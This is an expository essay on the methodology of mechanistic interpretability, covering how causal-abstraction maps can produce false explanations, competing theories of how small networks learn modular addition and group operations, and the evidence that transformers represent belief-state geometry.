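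Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers had already met this problem. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed, roughly, that an object runs a program if someone can map its physical states onto the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that such a loose definition is trivial. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures, and a program alternates between states X and Y. If we call the first and third temperatures X and the others Y, the rock has run the program by this definition.

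David Chalmers replied that such a mapping is not enough. A program also determines what would have happened with other inputs, and its state usually has several parts that affect one another. Chalmers therefore required each part of the program's state to correspond to a part of the object, with matching causal relations between the parts. The labels on the rock don't meet this requirement, because they describe only what the rock happened to do and a single temperature has no parts.

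Interchange interventions test much of what Chalmers wanted, since they change one part and check the effect. His requirement does not rule out the theorem, because an unrestricted map can mix all of a layer's neurons before dividing the result into "parts". Requiring the parts to be actual neurons would block the theorem, but it would also exclude (h₁ + h₂)/2, which clearly carries p in the two-bit network.

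Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that networks implement all these algorithms. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of bits. It computes whether the first pair match, and it computes the final answer directly from all four bits. It never separately computes whether the second pair match, but a map can recover this from the two results it does compute. Someone with that map can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts, which Geiger and colleagues think is enough for implementation. They add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. Their position is consistent, but it means that researchers who report that a network implements an algorithm tell us almost nothing unless they also describe the map.

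### Limiting the map in advance

Most researchers allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. It makes sense to try these first because neurons in the next layer can immediately use any variable that a weighted sum of activations recovers. Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm better predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs if its variables correspond to things the network uses.

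Allowing only linear maps can also hide a correct algorithm. If a linear map fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store the variable non-linearly, as small recurrent networks do with the onion code. But if a defender of the algorithm then switches to a flexible map, the claim can no longer fail the test. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such a variable non-linearly, but most researchers had looked only with linear methods.

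Linear maps can also confirm false claims. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron, g, that records the gender of a sentence's subject and affects nothing. Suppose g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another number in the same layer, n, makes the next verb "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each.

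Now let the map be V = g and R = n − g, which is linear and reversible. For "man", V is −1 and R is 0. If we replace V with 1, its value for "woman", and keep R at 0, then g becomes 1 and n becomes R + g = 1. The model now continues "The man" with "are". This link between gender and verb comes from the map, but the swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

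Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature, and they produced this one in a real model, Pythia-1B. They also found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B. A published benchmark paper had suggested that the model might use a carry variable when it adds two-digit numbers, but searches using rotations could not find one. After Sutter and colleagues allowed an extra linear adjustment to two coordinates of the rotated space, swaps changed the tens digit as the algorithm required.

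Removing those two coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Since 45% of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have done far worse. The high IIA is therefore poor evidence that the model normally uses these coordinates to carry. The result does not prove that the coordinates were unused, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

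Tighter restrictions on the maps help only partly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. This should make parasite features harder to create, because doing so often requires amplifying a small difference until it changes the output. But Sutter and colleagues proved that even rotations, which preserve length, can create them under stricter conditions.

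In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose taking the restrictions from linguistics instead. In one of their Turkish examples, the "n" in "sen" becomes an "ng" sound before the ending "ge". If a model has a variable for this rule, switching it off should bring back the plain "n". This is a risky prediction because it specifies which wrong form the model will produce. However, the approach needs an established theory of the task, which exists for Turkish pronunciation but not for most of what language models do. A model might also produce perfect Turkish by a method no linguist has described.

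### New inputs and simpler maps

A researcher can also reject maps that fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps for the Juana task on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low, which suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names. The outcome of such a test depends on what is new about the inputs, because the perfect scores on random models also came from new sentences, but ones that used names from training.

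A better test changes something that shouldn't matter if the algorithm is right. Geiger and colleagues mention a model that judges whether a price lies between two others. If the model compares numbers, a map trained on prices in dollars should still work for prices in Turkish lira. They report that variables found with linear maps have helped predict which variants of a task a model gets right. That is a novel prediction about behaviour, and it is much stronger evidence than another high IIA. A failure is harder to interpret, because the map may simply have needed more examples. A success can't completely rule out a false map either, because the theorem covers every input on the list, including those nobody has tried.

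Another possibility is to penalize maps for complexity, as Akaike's formula does. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Finding the simplest map that works therefore reveals something about training that the eight-layer map's score does not. But if a linear map scores 90% and a two-layer map 99%, nothing in causal abstraction determines how large the penalty for the second layer should be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

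The restriction to linear maps is therefore an assumption about how networks store information, though a reasonable one. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to believe it for Pythia because the linear maps improved along with the model, but they said they couldn't justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they had learned part of the task. A linear map's success still supports the claim that a network implements an algorithm if the same kind of map fails on random networks. But it can't rule out variables that the network stores non-linearly, because a search limited to linear maps would miss them.

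### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

One network can fit many algorithms even when every variable in the algorithm must correspond to particular neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to tell whether two bits differ. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that performed the task perfectly.

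They then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could stand for, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Several interpretations are possible because researchers have to choose the cutoff that divides a neuron's activations into 0 and 1. For example, a neuron that adds two bits outputs 0, 1 or 2. With a cutoff of 0.5, it detects whether at least one bit is 1, and with a cutoff of 1.5, it detects whether both are.

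Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fit, with a combined total of 159 perfect mappings. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could in principle single out one value. By the field's usual criteria, the explanation of this network is not identifiable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a network represents each variable.

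Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network has two pathways that can each do the task alone, an explanation that calls one sufficient doesn't contradict an explanation that calls the other sufficient. They conflict when someone claims that one pathway is how the network does the task. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the conflict, because several circuits may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

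Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so explanations of them might be less ambiguous, but nobody can check every circuit in one. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

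They suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This comparison works only if the explanations of the network also agree on inputs that nobody has tested. If two algorithms match on all the test data but differ on a rare input, they would lead a safety researcher to conflicting conclusions about that input.

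In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each network has a single true explanation, contained in its computations. They call an explanation faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts closely match the real ones at every layer, and they include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Predicting activations is a harder test than predicting outputs, and many of the rival readings might fail it. But an algorithm with a variable such as "carry the one" doesn't predict any activations until someone specifies how its variables map to them, so the result of this test also depends on the choice of map.

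### Explanations as estimates

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), find plausible explanations in random networks.

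They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then report how uncertain the result is. If many explanations fit equally well, as with the 85 circuits, the report should include the whole range instead of only one. This would stop researchers from presenting an arbitrary choice as a discovery, though it would not make an explanation identifiable.

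They also describe a general test against a null baseline. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 match the trained network's score, as we expect with the flexible maps for the Juana task, the p-value is 1. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs a p-value of 0.05/12 or less, which requires at least 239 random copies.

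Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes of the language model BERT. At every layer, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing but did not do significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". A trained language model may separate men from women far better than a random one does, so a parasite feature such as the false link between gender and verbs could easily beat a random baseline. A stricter null baseline keeps the trained network but tests an algorithm that nobody believes it implements. Sutter and colleagues did something similar with addition, using the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten. If a map can make "carry the one" add seven as easily as ten,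 its success with ten is very weak evidence that the model carries.

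## Modular addition: successive theories of a network that can be checked

Interpretations of large networks are hard to refute partly because nobody can test every input. Some researchers therefore study networks trained on tasks with only a few thousand inputs. One popular task is modular addition, in which the network adds a and b and gives the remainder after division by p, written a + b mod p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, in which four hours after 11 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Since 2023 researchers have proposed at least six accounts of how small networks do this task and closely related ones, and several conflict.

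### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking.

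Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained networks place each number on a circle and add by rotating. Suppose the modulus p is 5, so each step of 1 is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. Then 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, because 3 + 4 is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

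The network has only the coordinates of these points, so it has to combine sines and cosines. If w is 360° × k/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 3 and 4, with k = 1, these come to −0.81 and 0.59, the coordinates of the point at 144°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

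cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at whole turns. If p is prime, w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means that c is the right answer. Here are the scores for 3 + 4 mod 5:

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
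| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.69. Adding the second raises the lead to 2.5, because answers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on the other. Extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. When p is 113, a single frequency gives the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies.

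This account makes exact predictions. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. They also found that the circles formed gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

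### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and found networks that did not fit it. They fixed the networks' attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, so that every position counted equally. In the Clock, the right answer always gets the same score, but in these networks its score depended on the difference between a and b.

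They proposed that these networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint still carries information about the sum, but it lies closer to the centre when the points are farther apart. In this algorithm, the Pizza, the score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

If the two points are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, although the right answers are 12 and 2. A network that uses a single circle should therefore fail on pairs that are nearly opposite.

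When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. A similarly restricted Clock network showed no such dependence. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The dependence on a − b had prompted the Pizza theory, so the theory accommodates that result rather than predicting it. But the Pizza formula also determines which pairs should fail and by how much, which left Zhong and colleagues little room to adjust it.

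The result counted against universality, since similar networks had learned different circuits for the same task. Zhong and colleagues also found that, by their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

### Shuffling five cards

A few months earlier, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) had extended the Fourier algorithm to other tasks, although no conflicting result had made this necessary. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

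Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network represents each operation as a matrix (a square table of numbers) and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal) of the matrix for doing a and b and then undoing c. The trace is highest for the right answer, because undoing that answer cancels the combined effect of a and b. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

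The new theory implied that a network's scores for any finite group should be a sum of traces. In the card-shuffling network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. They found evidence for the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different matrices. Chughtai and colleagues therefore rejected "strong" universality, in which every network learns the same circuits, and kept a "weak" version, in which every network's circuits come from one family.

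Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the card-shuffling experiment and found a different mechanism. To work out whether two shuffles move the card in place 1 to place 5, a network needs to know only where the first shuffle puts that card and which place's card the second shuffle moves to place 5. A neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtract the value of one of these two places from the value of the other. If the result is zero, the two places are the same and the card ends up in place 5.

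The set of all shuffles of five cards that move card 1 to place 5 is a coset. There are 25 such sets, one for each combination of card and final place, and checking which of them contain a given shuffle is enough to identify it. This mechanism does not require matrix multiplication.

Most of the earlier evidence fitted both mechanisms. For the main kind of matrix in these networks, the trace is the number of cards that the proposed answer puts in the right place, minus one. If two of the five cards are in the right place, the trace is 1. A network that counts matching cards will therefore produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues made a precise and successful prediction about the scores, but it gave no reason to prefer the matrix explanation to the coset one.

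Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices in the weights, except for the simplest kind, a single number that records whether a shuffle is even or odd. They also tested a consequence that follows from their own account but not from the matrix account. If a neuron only has to distinguish zero from other results, a ReLU loses useful information by turning negative results into zero. When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks, accuracy remained perfect and the loss fell.

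### Proofs as a test of explanations

Stander and colleagues had relied heavily on interventions, such as reversing the sign of half of a neuron's input. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply and got qualitatively similar results. So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but results consistent with it were only weak evidence for it.

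Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network:

1. The program builds an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. For each input, it calculates by how much the right answer leads in the idealized network.
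3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the input as correct only if the lead is larger than the limit.

If the lead is 10 and the real network could reduce it by at most 6, the network must be right. If the network could reduce it by as much as 12, the program can't guarantee the answer, even if the network gets it right. A program could also prove the accuracy without an explanation, by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. An explanation therefore deserves credit only if it leads to a good guarantee with less computation.

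Wu and colleagues combined the previous two explanations into their own, in which the matrices act on a small set of vectors and only rearrange them. They trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five cards. The program based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and when Wu and colleagues looked inside those, they found that many did depart from the explanation.

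A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because the result also depends on how the informal explanation was translated into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, when Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to treat matrices of the same size alike. Wu and colleagues showed that the common kind needs a set of at least 5 vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. The difference in frequency was already known, but Wu and colleagues don't seem to have needed it to build their explanation. If so, it counts as a novel prediction by Worrall's test.

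### What the universal algorithm forbids

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to restore universality by describing the algorithm more abstractly. They had started with a narrower idea, that networks use the Chinese remainder theorem when p is not prime. This theorem allows a number to be recovered from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

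The early evidence supported the theory, but many networks used only one frequency that matched a factor of p, and their other frequencies matched none. The neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved much the same. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the theory. An exact coset in this task is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of p, such as 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 for the factor 3. They defined an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on a neuron's circle. If p is 7 and the circle's order is 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, then 3, 6 and 2 form an approximate coset. Neurons with different circles pick out different runs, and the right answer is the number these runs have in common. In this description, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out one algorithm.

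This could be a rescue by redefinition, since the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured still exist but no longer count. To find out, we can ask what the abstract version rules out. For the first layer, it rules out a great deal. With p = 59 and b fixed, the values of a that make a first-layer neuron fire should form a run on one of 29 possible circles. Fewer than 100,000 sets of values qualify, out of about 6 × 10¹⁷, so a neuron that fired for an arbitrary set would almost certainly be a counterexample.

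The claim about later layers is much weaker because it allows any linear combination of approximate cosets. Such combinations can produce any pattern, since subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four can leave a single number. The evidence about later layers comes from a more specific test, in which McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with sums of waves at the frequencies found in the first layer. The networks kept their perfect accuracy under a wide range of training conditions.

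The abstract version also led to a quantitative prediction. McCracken and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the rest, and found that this number grows with the logarithm of p. For at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score, their formula gives 4 frequencies for p = 100 and 8 for p = 10,000. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve. The prediction could easily have failed, because simpler networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable positions for the input numbers, learn about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the two kinds of network differ. Their formula shows that a few frequencies are enough, but it doesn't explain why training stops at a few.

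*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later made the theory easier to falsify. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumed that each first-layer neuron adds one wave in a to one wave in b, and that the network treats a and b alike. They proved that the layer's states for one frequency must then form either a filled disc, as in the Pizza, or a torus, the surface of a ring, and can't form the circle that the Clock requires. They then examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found the same disc in both.

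This is the best evidence that the abstract theory did more than relabel old results, since a circle in the Clock network would have counted against it. But two networks can share a shape in the first layer and still differ in later computation, and Zhong and colleagues had measured clear differences in the outputs. The claim that all these networks use the same class of shapes is also imprecise, because networks that join the two inputs end to end form a torus instead of a disc.

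Chughtai and colleagues had found the choice of circuits arbitrary, but *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that makes part of that choice predictable. Each neuron starts training with a random mixture of frequencies, and one comes to dominate. This is usually the frequency that starts out strongest and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are best aligned. The starting weights should therefore reveal which frequency each neuron will learn, and the theory would be contradicted if neurons regularly settled on weak, badly aligned frequencies. The paper proves its main results for neurons that square their inputs, but it also reports observing the same patterns in ReLU networks.

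For modular addition, the move to a more abstract algorithm was progressive in Lakatos's sense. The case for other groups is much weaker. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks solve every group task with exact or approximate cosets, and cite the card-shuffling results as support. But an exact coset counts as an approximate one by definition, so those results could not have contradicted the conjecture. In other groups, which elements are neighbours also depends on which operations count as a single step. Unless someone fixes those operations in advance, a defender could choose them to suit each network. McCracken and colleagues list the groups between the simplest and the most complex as untested.

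### Making a network ungrok

The theories so far concern what a trained network computes. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that already gets every training example right would switch to another method. In their theory, the network learns a memorizing circuit quickly and a generalizing circuit slowly. Weight decay gradually favours the more "efficient" circuit, meaning the one that can give equally confident answers with smaller weights.

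A memorizing circuit has to store every training example, so its weight-decay penalty grows with the dataset, while a generalizing circuit's penalty stays the same. Suppose that memorizing adds 1 unit of penalty per example and generalizing adds 1,000 units in total. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, and above that the generalizing circuit has the smaller one. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 1,000 examples.

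From this reasoning, Varma and colleagues predicted a behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. A network that has already grokked and is then trained further on a dataset below the critical size should go back to memorizing and lose its ability to generalize. They called this ungrokking. Generalization should drop suddenly as the dataset shrinks past the critical size, and the strength of weight decay should not affect the final accuracy.

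They trained networks on all the pairs for p = 113, then continued training on smaller subsets. Accuracy on the omitted pairs dropped sharply from high to nearly zero around a certain subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. These networks saw no new examples, whereas the forgetting researchers already knew about happens when networks learn new tasks. That kind of forgetting also gives no reason to expect a threshold that is independent of weight decay. The result therefore counts as novel by both Musgrave's test and Popper's.

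The other new behaviour, semi-grokking, is weaker evidence. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and improve late in training to only middling accuracy. It might also settle on one circuit, and the theory did not predict which would happen. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly semi-grokked, which showed that the behaviour is possible. Varma and colleagues acknowledge, however, that its absence would not have refuted the theory.

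Varma and colleagues also report that networks sometimes grok without any weight decay, which they treat as an anomaly. They suggest that training itself favors efficient circuits, as weight decay does, but more weakly. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay is reduced, but researchers already knew about that slowdown. Someone could test the suggestion by predicting the dataset size at which a network should ungrok without weight decay, then checking whether it does.

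### Why mistakes came to light

These theories were easier to check because researchers could run a network on every possible input and train a hundred copies in a short time. The theories also gave formulas for the scores, so a critic could point to the input pairs where a formula failed. Researchers could also test theories from outside the field this way. Neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers, says that a trained network spreads p classes evenly over p − 1 dimensions, which would be 112 dimensions for p = 113. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition instead arrange the answers in two-dimensional circles, one for each frequency, so even five frequencies take up only 10 dimensions.

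Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues disagreed about networks of the same design, even though these networks can be measured completely. Complete measurement did let later researchers settle parts of the disagreement by returning to the same task, and sometimes to the same networks. That would be far harder with a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, too many to check. A proof could in principle cover them all without running each one, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* finds that even in small networks, the parts of the weights that an explanation leaves out act as errors with no known structure. These errors compound through the calculation until the proof guarantees nothing useful.

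## Belief-state geometry: a shape predicted before it was measured

Nanda and colleagues found the modular-addition algorithm by reverse-engineering a trained network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first calculated a fractal from the process that generated the training data, then looked for it in the activations of a network trained on that data.

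### Two updates in a triangle

A hidden Markov model moves at random among states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The main example, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the resulting state's letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 85%, and each other letter with probability 7.5%.

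An observer who knows these numbers can calculate how likely each state is. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. After each letter, the observer updates it in three steps:

1. Allow for a possible move, by replacing each probability p with 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p).
2. Multiply each result by the chance that this state emits the letter just seen.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

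Before any letter appears, each state has probability 1/3. If the first letter is A, step 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and steps 2 and 3 give 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If B comes next, step 1 gives 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. Multiplying by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and dividing by their total gives 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 fix a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. With the corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the observer's beliefs move like this:

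| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Position in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0.50, 0.29) |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | (0.11, 0.06) |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | (0.62, 0.05) |

Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle towards the first corner, and B and C do the same for the other two corners. A second letter turns these three triangles into nine, and a third into 27. Repeating the same few operations produces a fractal, as Paul Riechers explained in an interview with Filan (2024), episode 36 of the podcast AXRP. Anyone can draw this fractal from the numbers above without training a network.

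### What the theory implies, and what it leaves open

The prediction comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction. Its main principle is that a predictor must distinguish two histories if they imply different futures, and can otherwise treat them as the same. A predictor must therefore distinguish histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

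For recurrent networks, which carry a state from one symbol to the next, a theorem implies that an optimal predictor's state contains all this information. Shai and colleagues call the extension to transformers a hypothesis. They also expected transformers to represent beliefs linearly, so that a weighted sum of activations would recover each probability, but computational mechanics doesn't imply this. Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for why it should be true, and someone had hand-built a transformer that predicts one such process perfectly with beliefs that are not linear. Linearity was therefore an auxiliary assumption, related to the disputed claim that networks encode features as directions.

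### The experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 dimensions in its residual stream, to predict the next letter of Mess3 from up to ten letters. They never showed it the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible sequence, calculated the correct belief for each, and used linear regression to find the map

b ≈ Wa + c

from the activations a in the last layer to the beliefs b. W is a table of weights and c a list of constants, chosen to minimize the squared error. The mapped points closely resembled the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

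Several controls supported the result. The fractal was blurred early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted to a random 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with another sequence's belief, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

The shuffling test rules out a regression so flexible that it can fit any shape to any activations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses it for the same reason. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because shuffling breaks every connection between activations and inputs, including those that exist in an untrained network. The comparison across training is better evidence that the network learned the structure.

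### How surprising was the fractal?

The post that first announced the result, under the same title as the paper, called the fractal an a priori prediction. That is fair, given the dates. Nobody adjusted the shape to fit the activations, and the match between them would be a remarkable coincidence if activations had nothing to do with beliefs.

However, a duller theory implies the same shape. Suppose the network represents only the probabilities of the next letter. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is A is

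0.114 + 0.659 × (probability of state 1),

and the same formula holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. The next-letter probabilities therefore form the same fractal, only smaller. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to output that fractal, whatever it represents inside. If the network also held these probabilities in linear form, the regression would recover the belief triangle from them. By Musgrave's test, then, the famous picture gives no reason to prefer the belief theory.

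### A process that separates the theories

The second process in the paper does separate them. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 beliefs about which state the process is in, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit.

Suppose one observer knows that a new group of three bits is about to start, and another knows that a group has just started with a 0. Both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. But the second observer knows that the next two bits will be equal, while the first can't predict whether they will be. A network that kept only next-bit probabilities would lose this difference.

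Shai and colleagues found the 36 beliefs when they ran the regression on the activations of all the layers, joined into one long list. They did not find them in any single layer, including the last. Distances between next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs.

They explained the missing structure by the transformer's design. Information can pass from one position to later ones only through attention, and no attention follows the last layer. The network can therefore discard any distinction there that doesn't affect the next bit. This follows from the theory and the design together, but Shai told Filan that "we were not looking for that finding" and that the theory explained it in hindsight. The announcement had already described the same problem in unpublished runs and given the same explanation.

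The prediction was that the beliefs would be somewhere in the network. Reading them from all layers together was an adjustment made to fit the results. The explanation is also incomplete, since it shows why the last layer can lose the beliefs but not why every earlier layer lacks some of them.

The new measurement also gave the regression more freedom. Four layers of 64 dimensions supply 256 activations, and this process can produce at most 512 ten-bit sequences. For Mess3, the regression used 64 activations and 59,049 full-length sequences. The extra freedom alone can't easily explain the result, because the error fell as the network's predictions improved. Researchers could test the explanation fairly by taking new processes and predicting beforehand, from their next-symbol probabilities, which beliefs should disappear from the last layer.

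### A perfect picture along unused directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used interventions to test the regression on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. Ordinary regression again recovered the triangle almost perfectly. But when they moved the activations along the directions from the regression, the network's predictions barely changed.

Regression can go wrong this way because of how it assigns weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently, the weight on each direction is

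w = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty),

and ordinary regression has no penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction that hardly varies dominates. A penalty of 0.01 brings both weights to about 0.1. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the squared weight.

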